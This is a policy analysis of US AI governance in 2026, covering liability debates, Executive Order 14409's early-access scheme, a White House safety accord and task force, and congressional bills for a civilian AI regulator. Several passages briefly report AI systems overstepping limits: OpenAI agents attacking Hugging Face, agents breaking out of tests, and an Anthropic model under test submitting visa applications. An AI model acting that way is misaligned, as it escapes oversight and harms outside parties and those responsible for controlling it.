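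Cairncross wants the government to know what models can do. He praised CAISI's work with companies on testing, and his office had proposed a large evaluation centre under the director of national intelligence, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. But he opposes letting the government use what it learns to dictate how companies build models. This position is coherent, though it leaves open what officials should do when a test goes badly and the developer wants to release the model anyway.

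### Speed as a defence

Sacks and Cairncross also argue that fast progress protects American computers. In May Sacks told Fox Business that what American labs did was not the "real issue", because Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within about six months. He wanted to use that time to "harden our systems", according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting*. In September Cairncross said that the United States and its allies were "buying time for our systems to become more secure", according to CyberScoop's *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*.

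On this view, the country with the best model can find its own weaknesses first, so its hospitals and power companies can repair them before an attacker with a slightly worse model finds them. Every month that American companies lose leaves one month less for repairs. Cairncross's office has pilot projects using AI to protect rural hospitals and defence infrastructure. According to *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026), he also told chief executives to monitor the AI agents they put into critical systems, because a poorly supervised agent can itself become a weakness.

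This is the deregulatory side's best security argument, because it gives a few months' lead a practical use. But it depends on defenders getting the model before attackers do, because repairs take time. An official who takes the argument seriously should want both fast development and a period of early access for defenders. The draft order that Sacks helped stop in May offered that early access and did not restrict development.

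### Liability in place of rules

Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, made the market-oriented case to the House Financial Services Committee on 15 September. He said "the best way to guarantee safety is that the creators are liable for what ...". He also said AI companies were asking for a "blank check on liability" and urged Congress not to give them one (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*).

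Bessent was only partly right about what the companies wanted. In his essay, Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" while the industry worked on voluntary standards. The waiver was probably meant to let competitors discuss a slowdown without breaking competition law. A company with such a waiver would still have to pay the victims of a cyber attack if a court held it responsible. OpenAI had earlier backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harms from AI, which is much closer to what Bessent described.

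The economic reasoning behind his position is that liability gives developers a financial reason to prevent harm. Suppose a developer sees a 1% chance that its model will cause $1 billion of damage for which a court would make it pay. The expected cost is $10 million, so the developer should be willing to spend up to that amount on safeguards that remove the risk. No official has to decide which safeguards work, and the developer can change them as soon as it learns of better ones, which is an advantage if written rules really do go out of date within days. Insurance can add to the pressure, because an insurer has reason to inspect its clients and charge careless ones more.

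Very large harms are a problem for liability, because a company can't pay out more than it has. If an attack could cause $1 trillion of damage and the developer is worth $100 billion, most of the loss falls on other people and the developer has too little reason to prevent it. Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, reports that Bessent defended liability on CNBC by mocking companies that warn of disaster and then ask for legal protection. His example was a lab employee who warns of a 10% chance of "an extinction-level event". But liability works worst for extinction, since nobody would be left to sue.

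Smaller cyber attacks raise a different problem, because it is hard to establish who is responsible. A hospital whose records are stolen may not know which AI model the criminals used, if any. Even if it does, a court has to divide the blame among the criminals, the AI developer, the maker of the faulty software and the hospital itself, which may have ignored an update. Courts would settle such questions slowly, one case at a time. In another CyberScoop article, Johnson quotes a warning that "bad facts make bad law", meaning that an unusual early case can set a precedent that fits later cases badly.

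The insurers AIG, WR Berkley and Great American have asked for permission to exclude AI from their liability cover, according to the National Education Policy Center. A developer without insurance still has to pay claims against it, so it has some reason to be careful. But no insurer checks its work, and it may be unable to pay the people it harms.

Barack Obama objected to the whole approach at a Colgate University event on 18 September. He summarised the administration's view as trusting that people would sue if AI turned out to be dangerous, and replied, "That's not how we treat airlines or drug companies or food companies." Airlines are liable for crashes, but they also have to pass inspections before they fly. The United States generally uses both liability and advance checks in such industries, where a mistake could kill many people.

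Bessent could answer that inspectors understand how aircraft fail and have decades of accidents to learn from, while nobody yet has a comparable test for AI. That is a better reason to keep early requirements modest than to have none, especially for hacking, where evaluators already have usable tests.

Bessent is less of a purist than his testimony suggests. He oversees the Treasury's vulnerability clearinghouse, now called Gold Eagle, and he reportedly supported the voluntary review that Sacks opposed. He also told the committee that the country needed more American open-source models to compete with Chinese firms, which copy from closed American ones (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). That fits poorly with relying on liability, because once thousands of strangers have downloaded and modified a model, it is hard to say how much of the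 resulting harm its original developer should pay for.

Trump relies on the threat of Justice Department action rather than on civil lawsuits or rules. He wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and in his post of 21 September he said the department would "rein things in if we have to". He did not say which laws it would use or what conduct would prompt it to act, so the threat gives developers little guidance on how to behave.

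### Testing the race argument

The most systematic critique is *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) by Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University. Its target is the belief Abiri calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", that a country should give up safety oversight now to win the AI race and fix any problems afterwards. Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that there is a race and asks whether deregulation would help win it. The belief makes sense only if the lead lasts, oversight slows companies enough to matter, and arriving first brings more security than hasty deployment destroys.

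Abiri argues against a lasting lead by citing how quickly Chinese models caught up. On Chatbot Arena, where users compare the answers of two models, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China and attracted $109 billion of private investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. Abiri attributes the narrowing to falling costs, published research, open models and the movement of researchers between employers.

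The numbers are old for this field, and neither test measures hacking. Scores on a test like MMLU also bunch together once the best models get most questions right, which understates the leader's advantage. The bigger problem with using these numbers against Sacks is that he agrees the lead is short. He and Cairncross don't need it to last decades if they can use it to repair American computers. Their case fails only if a few months is too little time for useful repairs, or if the government and companies waste that time.

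Fast copying is also a problem for Abiri's argument. If Chinese developers can match an American model within months, an American rule that delays a dangerous capability also gains only months. Abiri's data are therefore a reason not to expect too much from either deregulation or controls that apply only to American companies.

Abiri collects examples of oversight that helped innovation. Britain's financial regulator let firms try new products in a supervised "sandbox" and cut the time they needed for authorisation by 40%. A review of 58 studies found that environmental rules tended to encourage innovation. After Congress reformed American drug approval, the median review time fell from 26.6 months to 9.9. Abiri admits that some regulation does damage and cites the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, which raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a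 year and hit small banks hardest.

Several of these examples show that good regulation is better than bad regulation, but Sacks is comparing regulation with none. The sandbox was faster than the regulator's usual procedure, and the new drug reviews were faster than the old ones. Even the new drug reviews take longer than the six-to-nine-month lead he thinks America has. Carmakers and drug companies also compete over many years, so they have more time to recover the cost of a rule.

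Abiri refutes the claim that Chinese companies face no rules. Since 2023 China has required security assessments and content reviews before companies offer generative AI to the public. One of these held back Baidu's ERNIE Bot for about six months, although Abiri says that most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks. The ERNIE case shows that Beijing will delay a national champion, but also that a new review process can set a company back by half a year, which is what Sacks fears.

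In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) come closer to a position both sides could accept. They argue that some measures make AI safer with almost no harm to innovation, but they also advise against overregulating in the short term while the government builds up its ability to act later. Their argument weakens the claim that all oversight slows AI development, without relying on the more doubtful claim that the benefits of oversight usually outweigh its burdens.

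Finally, Abiri disputes the idea that developing advanced AI first makes a country safer. Abiri predicts that unregulated racing will make cyber attacks and disinformation easier in the near term and later spread the means to build biological weapons. In the long run, it could leave governments with systems they can't control. Each country's deregulation also gives its rivals a reason to deregulate, hence the title. The near-term prediction is convincing for models released to everyone, since foreign attackers can use them too. It is less convincing for a developer that moves fast but restricts access, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

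The position Abiri attacked was also bolder than the one officials held by mid-2026. By then, Sacks wanted stronger defences and Cairncross supported voluntary testing. The critique is stronger against Trump's slogan about winning than against Sacks's and Cairncross's arguments about buying time.

### The White House dispute of May 2026

The disagreement became public early that month. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying whether future AI models should go through a process "just like an FDA drug". Sacks and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, quickly played the remark down. Hassett then told CNBC that nobody wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs", Axios reported.

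Meanwhile, Cairncross's office was drafting an order with AI companies. TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026), which relays a Politico report, cites a source who said the office had begun talking to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others in late April and had asked their representatives to sign non-disclosure agreements. The source said the draft never went through the usual review by other agencies. Companies reportedly pushed to shorten the draft's early-access period from 90 days to 14.

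Two unnamed senior officials described three camps to Politico.

| Camp | Reported members | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Light regulation | David Sacks | Few burdens on companies competing with China |
| Voluntary early access | Susie Wiles, Scott Bessent | A first look at new models, with the companies' consent |
| Tighter restrictions | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy Emil Michael | Stronger limits on models like Mythos, to keep them out of China's hands |

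One of the officials placed Cairncross "in the middle", trying to satisfy the companies and protect the government. Concern about China motivated the camps on either side of him. Hegseth and Michael feared that China would get hold of American models, while Sacks feared that it would build better ones.

The Next Web divided the factions differently, into the Commerce Department, the intelligence agencies and aides sympathetic to industry. Commerce and the intelligence agencies both wanted testing but disagreed about who should do it. The two accounts are compatible, because officials were arguing about both how strict the government should be and which agency should be in charge. Days after CAISI announced its new testing agreements on 5 May, its staff were told to take the web page down, and a person familiar with the matter told Axios that they got no explanation.

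On Wednesday 20 May, the White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to watch Trump sign the order the next afternoon. Officials believed that Sacks supported it, but that night he began saying the voluntary review might one day become mandatory, AFP reported. On Thursday morning he called Trump. The White House canceled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying in.

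Trump said publicly that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. An unnamed source in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* said more bluntly that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted". The account of Sacks's call also rests on unnamed officials, but several outlets reported it, and the objections they attribute to him match what he has said publicly.

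The role of other businessmen is less certain. The Washington Post reported that last-minute calls from Sacks, Elon Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, persuaded Trump not to sign. Axios said all three spoke to him between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Semafor, also citing unnamed people, reported that the three found allies in Hassett's council and the vice president's office, and that OpenAI had supported the order. Musk called the Post's story "false" and said Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign. Meta said the same about Zuckerberg. Musk and Meta therefore acknowledge the conversations but dispute their timing. Without a record of the calls, only Sacks's influence on the decision is reasonably well supported.

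The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) later cited the administration's "susceptibility to outside interests" as a reason to doubt its oversight of AI. The episode supports that complaint even if Musk and Zuckerberg called too late to matter, because one adviser with no formal role in drafting the order could stop it in a morning. But the order was only delayed, as one of the officials who spoke to Politico had insisted, and on 2 June Trump signed a version with a shorter period of early access.

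## Government access before release without a licence

The order that Trump signed on 2 June was a compromise that let security agencies see the most capable models before other organisations did, but left developers to decide whether and when to release them. Axios had reported on 5 May, in *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), that some officials wanted first access to new models without the power to block them. In the six months after the order, the administration added an unpublished framework, an accord with six companies and a task force. Formally, companies take part in all of these arrangements voluntarily.

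### Why officials might not want a veto

Network defenders can get the early access they want without the power to ban the model. Congress would have to create that power, and an agency would have to hire people to use it. A voluntary scheme can start within weeks with existing agency staff.

Officials may also learn more about a model if they cannot block its release. A developer can make a test much more informative by explaining strange results or pointing out abilities the testers had not thought to look for. If the testers could ban the model, the developer would have a reason to show them less.

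The compromise also leaves responsibility with the company, which fits Bessent's preference for liability. If a model helped criminals to rob a bank, its developer could not tell a court that the government had judged it safe, because no agency would have approved it.

Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the largest developers, all welcomed the order. The scheme can't work without these companies, but their support is poor evidence that it makes anyone safer, because a company might welcome mild oversight to avoid strict oversight.

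The scheme cannot stop a developer from staying away, or from taking part, getting an alarming result and releasing the model anyway. A source told Axios that it relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that "China doesn't care about that" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). The biggest American developers probably do care, because they want federal customers and favourable policy.

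### What Executive Order 14409 contains

The official text the White House issued on 2 June is about three pages long. Section 3, its central part, required the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA) to build the scheme within 60 days. They had to consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department (through NIST's director). The text does not mention CAISI, although the centre was already testing models for the government.

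The scheme starts with a classified benchmark, a set of tests that lets officials compare the hacking abilities of different models. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train a model to do well or badly on the tests, and prevents them from working out for themselves whether a model is above the threshold. Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

The NSA's director makes the designation and has to consult several other officials, including the national cyber director and the head of CISA, but the text doesn't give them a veto. The benchmark covers only "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

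The designation does not itself oblige the developer to do anything. Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is still working on meets the definition. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The terms of the government's access protect the developer's trade secrets and guard against leaks and theft.

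Thirty days is therefore a maximum, and a developer could offer a week. The period also ends when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Under the text, a developer could give the government 30 days, give selected banks and software makers another 60, and only then sell the model to everyone. Some press accounts are unclear about this. For example, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) describes a submission before "public release".

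The developer and the government choose those partners together, whereas in April Anthropic picked the members of Project Glasswing itself. Officials can now press for a particular hospital network or power company to get the model early, and they can object to a partner they distrust. Early access is also commercially valuable, since a security firm with the model can offer its clients a service that competitors can't. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported in August that it was still unclear who the partners would be and whether any foreign government would qualify.

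Section 2 created the Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws, which is supposed to divide up the search for flaws and help distribute patches. Without coordination, ten organisations using similar models to search the same program will find many of the same flaws and send ten sets of reports to the same few programmers. The NSA is one of the agencies the Treasury consults, but the text does not oblige it to hand over a flaw it would rather keep for spying.

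The administration's promise not to license models, in section 3(c), rules out reading section 3 as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This is narrower than a ban on licensing, because Congress could still pass a licensing law. Section 5 also leaves agencies' existing legal powers unchanged, and ten days after the signing the administration used one of them, export control, against Anthropic.

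The order's only criminal provision, section 4, directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers or to commit further crimes once inside. A developer that declines to show its model to the government commits no offence under the order. But under section 5(c), the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company that thinks officials have kept its model too long or unfairly rejected a partner would have to sue under another law.

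Lawyers advising companies in June read the order as more consequential than its mild wording. Ropes & Gray (2026) called it "voluntary in form" but said it builds "significant institutional architecture". Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggested that the framework could become a foundation for more substantial oversight, and that developers should consider allowing for the 30 days in their release plans. If most developers do so, government access will become a normal part of product launches without any further rule.

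### From 90 days to 30

The signed order is almost the same as the version Trump refused to sign in May, after Sacks objected. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, describes the signed text as nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May. The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), found two notable differences. The signed order shortens the period of government access from up to 90 days to up to 30, and adds the commerce secretary to the officials who must be consulted. Some people in the industry had wanted 14 days.

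The May draft was also voluntary, according to *Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models* (Axios, 2026), published the day before the planned signing. The change therefore addressed the complaint that reviews would slow companies down, but not Sacks's other worry that a voluntary review would one day become compulsory.

A simple calculation illustrates how much the 60 lost days might matter. If a new model exposes flaws in a large number of systems, and their owners patch half of the remaining vulnerable systems every 60 days, the share still unpatched after *t* days is (1/2)^(*t*/60). This patching rate is an illustrative assumption, not a measured rate.

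The middle column of the table assumes that patches are ready on the first day. In practice, someone has to find each flaw, confirm it and write the patch, so the last column assumes this takes 14 days before installation starts.

| Head start for defenders | Still unpatched if patches are ready at once | Still unpatched if patches take 14 days to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 85% | 100% |
| 30 days | 71% | 83% |
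| 90 days | 35% | 42% |

On these assumptions, the dispute over 14 or 30 days mattered fairly little, because most systems would still be open to attack either way. Ninety days would help much more, but a third of systems would still be exposed, and reducing that to a tenth would take about 200 days. If Sacks was right in May that Chinese models would have similar abilities within about six months, defenders who started at once would still have about an eighth of their systems to patch when those models arrived.

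The partners' access lengthens the head start. If the government has a model for 30 days and the partners then have it for another 60, defenders get 90 days in total, as long as repairs begin during the government's 30 days. How officials use their access may therefore matter as much as how long it lasts. If the NSA spends its 30 days testing classified networks and tells no software makers what it finds, everyone else's repairs begin on day 31.

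The formula is also too simple, because an average does not show how much patching times vary. A browser that updates itself may be safe within days, while a hospital scanner may never get a patch, and the last few unpatched machines may be the ones that matter most. A longer wait also delays useful products and gives a spy or thief more time to steal the model before its release.

### The August framework

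A White House official told Semafor that the three departments had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. On 4 August officials presented it to companies at the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller firms attended, according to Forlini. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had still not published the framework by 10 September. The order doesn't require publication.

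According to people briefed on the framework, cited in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), a covered frontier model is now a closed-source model with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that presents national security risks. The June order didn't mention whether a model was open or closed, and it considered only cyber capability, while "national security risks" could include much else. The sources said that the framework doesn't clearly define either of the new terms. The classified benchmark may clarify them, but outsiders can't tell whether it does.

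Open-weight models are exempt for now, and the framework reportedly states that nothing in it restricts them after release. One practical reason is that the government can't arrange a period of exclusive access to a model anyone can already download. But that doesn't explain why a developer couldn't submit an open-weight model before publishing it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could.

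The exemption could help those companies by sparing them a review, or hurt them if customers come to prefer models that look government-approved. It also leaves out the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most, although a voluntary American scheme would hardly have reached them anyway. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that the administration might extend the framework to open models.

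During the review, the models are supposed to stay in high-security storage, with detailed logs of who uses them. Axios' sources said that "employees would be limited from accessing models", and Nolan took "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If that is right, the framework goes well beyond the order, because a company would have to restrict its own use of a new model while the government examined it. AI companies use unreleased models in their research, so this could slow development of the next model as well as delay the sale of this one. It would also reduce the risk from internal use, which release rules don't cover. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July came from inside the company.

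Officials reportedly asked companies to submit models that were nearly ready to launch, rather than early versions. Testers then see something close to what customers will get, and the company doesn't have to repeat the process after every change. But the government learns about a dangerous ability after the developer has spent its money and set a launch date. This timing suits network defenders better than officials who mainly want to avoid surprise.

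The framework also lacks a process for companies to report publicly when a model causes harm in the outside world before its release. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) called this a significant gap after the Hugging Face attack. The article also reported that companies sent back edits to a draft and were later left "essentially relying on memory" for what the framework contained.

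Companies that weren't invited know even less. Semafor reported fears in the industry that these companies would stay out because they didn't know what they would be agreeing to. A Semafor commentary took a milder view, that testing is still so immature that "there isn't a ball to hide yet". The vague definitions partly support that view, but they would also fit with officials wanting to keep their options open.

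### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The June order covers who sees a model before release. On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers how a developer supervises its own models. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Later reports name xAI's parent company, SpaceX. Microsoft, which had attended the August meeting, is not on the list.

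The accord has four parts: technical controls on models, an internal team to monitor their safety, an outside auditor and board oversight. The emphasis on companies' own controls makes sense after AI agents broke out of tests over the summer. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

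The Super Intelligence Force, the task force under Jay Clayton, became responsible for carrying out the accord. It adopted its charter on 15 October, at its first official meeting. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that this started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for working out how the government should handle AI. The task force also asked the president's council of science advisers, which Sacks co-chairs, for a report on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability".

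*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes how the leaders divided the work. Clayton and Cairncross run a working group on the accord. Emil Michael, who reportedly wanted tighter restrictions in May, is building a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The system would fill part of the gap in the August framework, although the public would not receive the warnings.

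The task force responded to an incident before its first meeting. A State Department spokesman quoted in Gold (2026), *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, said an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders then warned all AI companies that late notification, inadequate correction and a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated". They did not specify the consequences, and Stan cites a Bloomberg report that the October meeting discussed no new laws or rules.

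On 3 December the task force met the six companies again, and they agreed on dates. The table is based on the White House statement as reported in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| What each company is to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
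| Publish a plan, with dates, for technical controls on its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members meet and check that it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

The controls are meant to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This aim is specific enough that an auditor could check some of it, for example by testing whether a model under test can reach the internet.

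The dates make it possible to check whether a company has done what it promised, which was hard with the September text. But a company could meet every deadline without becoming much safer. It has to hire an auditor by the end of December, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The standards are internal, so a month after being hired, the auditor may end up checking each company against rules the company wrote for itself. The board only has to "aim" to meet. In October and December the administration was still getting companies to set up oversight, and there were no findings to report yet.

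### Whether a company can refuse

None of these arrangements has its own penalty. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as "nonbinding", and the June order rules out using its access scheme as a licence. The risk to a company that refuses comes from the government's other powers over it.

The best evidence is the case of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in June, before the framework existed. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) reports that two White House offices, those of the national cyber director and the science adviser, asked OpenAI to limit the launch. OpenAI agreed, but Altman told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Yicai, reports that the first users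 were a small group of trusted partners, each of whom officials had to approve individually. The general launch followed on 9 July, two weeks after the request became public.

The June order provides for early access and a joint choice of partners, but not for asking a company to hold back a launch. OpenAI could have refused, but it had just seen the government use export controls to force Anthropic's newest models off the market. That probably played some part in its decision, although Axios also reported that OpenAI had been cooperating with officials on its own initiative. By contrast, Google said on 21 July that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model, and Forlini mentions no restriction on that launch.

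Government contracts also put pressure on companies. TechTarget doubted that the review would be voluntary in practice for companies that sell, or are bidding to sell, to federal agencies. Trump's June memorandum adds to this concern. Small Wars Journal (2026) lists among its key directives an order to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies.

That threat is less direct than it looks, though, because a developer that declined a pre-release review would not clearly be acting against the memorandum. Officials could more easily quietly choose a competitor for the next contract, and the developer might never be able to prove why it lost.

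Andrew Ferguson, a vice chairman of the task force, also heads the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive their customers. The accord's promise to have an outside audit isn't binding, but the commission could in principle act against a signatory that advertised an audit it never had.

Several observers have concluded that the government already approves models in all but name. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto gating mechanism". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that it was a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary than Biden's rules. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described it to Yicai as a system of soft compliance in which a company has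 no real room to refuse once the White House decides that its model is a security risk.

They are probably right about the leading American developers of closed models. These companies have a lot to lose and have watched the government act against one of them. VandeHei's report of rejected models, if correct, strengthens the case. But no developer is known to have released a covered model over the government's objection, so nobody has tested how far officials would go.

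The present arrangement is also worse for developers than licensing in one respect. A licensing law would normally set out the standard applicants had to meet and how long the agency had to decide, and would let rejected applicants appeal. A developer that gets a call from the White House has none of these protections. Theresa Payton, a White House chief information officer under George W. Bush, told Mitchell that no one really understands what will put a model in the "penalty box".

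The scheme is more fully voluntary for other developers. A small company that has no federal contracts and publishes its weights risks little by refusing, and under the August framework officials may not even ask. The pressure is therefore greatest on companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which were already testing their models with the government and restricting the most dangerous ones, and weakest on companies that might publish a dangerous model without telling anyone first.

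## The case for a civilian regulator created by law

Some members of Congress accept that models like Mythos are dangerous and want a law that puts a civilian agency in charge, with published rules and courts that can overrule it. They don't want the White House to manage the danger through voluntary agreements and telephone calls. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) counted three serious bills of this kind. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

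### Reasons for a statute

A president can cancel an executive order at any time. Biden's reporting duties for developers lasted 15 months before Trump repealed them, and the next president could do the same to Trump's early-access scheme. A statute lasts until Congress changes it. It can also create penalties that an order can't, such as a fine for a developer that hides an accident.

Supporters also want developers and the public to know the rules. The NSA's threshold is classified and the August framework is unpublished, so a company can't check its own model against either. The FRONTIER Act, which House members introduced in July, would require the regulator to publish draft rules and consider comments before adopting them. A regulator could publish the standard but keep the test questions secret, as examination boards do, so that developers couldn't train their models to do well on those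 questions.

The evaluators would not work for the developer. Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, says "No industry gets to police itself" in her office's statement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff, also a California Democrat, compares AI to social media, where he thinks Congress failed by letting companies regulate themselves. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he calls for independent monitors inside AI companies and says a law is needed to make every company accept them.

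A civilian regulator created by law would give developers a right of appeal, which Executive Order 14409 doesn't. That could attract even companies that dislike regulation, since the government already puts pressure on the largest of them.

Finally, the NSA's threshold measures only hacking ability. The FRONTIER Act also covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, models that escape their developer's control, and models that commit what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. It applies to models that a company uses only internally, too. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents in July would probably have counted as a "loss of control", which developers would have to report even if the model was never for sale.

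### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The full name of the bill, H.R. 9925, is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the July version divides developers into three tiers. Each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Which companies | Main duties |
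|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks; report serious safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly outside audit; report catastrophic risks |
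| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Hire a licensed verifier to assess its safety measures continuously |

An auditor checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, while a verifier, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation, judges whether the framework and the company's other precautions are good enough. A company that follows a weak framework could therefore pass the audit but fail the verification.

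To pass, a very large developer has to reduce catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) directs verifiers to consider the probability and size of both the risks and the benefits. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $500 billion of damage and is expected to bring $5 billion in benefits. The expected damage is $500 million, so a verifier who compared only the expected values would approve it. Another might refuse to accept even a small chance of such a disaster. The definition doesn't settle which verifier is right, and much of the evidence about benefits would probably come from the company that wants to sell the model.

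A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

A provisional order can rest on a preliminary finding and lasts up to 45 days. A final order requires a written finding and lasts up to 90 days, so the two together could stop a model for 135 days before the secretary needed a new finding. The developer can ask for a quick hearing, where the secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to the federal district court in Washington. The model stays restricted during these proceedings.

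Most violations carry fines of up to $1 million a day. A company that spends $10 billion on AI over three years spends about $9 million a day, so it could afford one such fine for quite a while. Defying an emergency order can bring a fine of up to $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully is a crime.

One weakness of the July text as a long-term design is that it lets the regulator raise the computing and spending thresholds but not lower them. If better algorithms greatly reduce the computing needed to train dangerous models, as Belfield feared, such a model could fall below 10²⁶ operations and escape the law until Congress amended it.

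The regulator would also have little independence from the White House. The commerce secretary would appoint a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would write the rules and license the verifiers. Howard Lutnick, the current secretary, has reportedly already invited two White House officials to help run CAISI. A statute would give such officials less freedom to act in secret, but a president could still choose a regulator who rarely uses the law.

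### How the bills differ

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that the act adds a new category of catastrophic risk, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors with little human help. According to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, the act also creates an Office of AI Security, fines companies for near misses, and guarantees verifiers access from inside the companies.

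On the same day, Jacobs announced the SAFE (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations) AI Act with Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. Its sponsors released a discussion draft in the first week of December, the same week Schiff's MONITOR Act appeared. The table compares these bills with a draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress.

| | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act draft | MONITOR Act | Anthropic's draft |
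|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Licensed private verifiers | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent verifiers | Independent evaluators registered with Commerce |
| Who may block a release, and on what showing | Commerce secretary, on a finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce secretary, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous | The government, by withholding approval | The government, by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk |
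| Licence needed for release | No | No, but models must meet federal safety standards | Yes | No |
| Reports | Safety incidents and catastrophic risks; the revision adds more incidents | Safety incidents | Schiff wanted monitors to report the risks they find | Imminent risks, which evaluators report within 72 hours |
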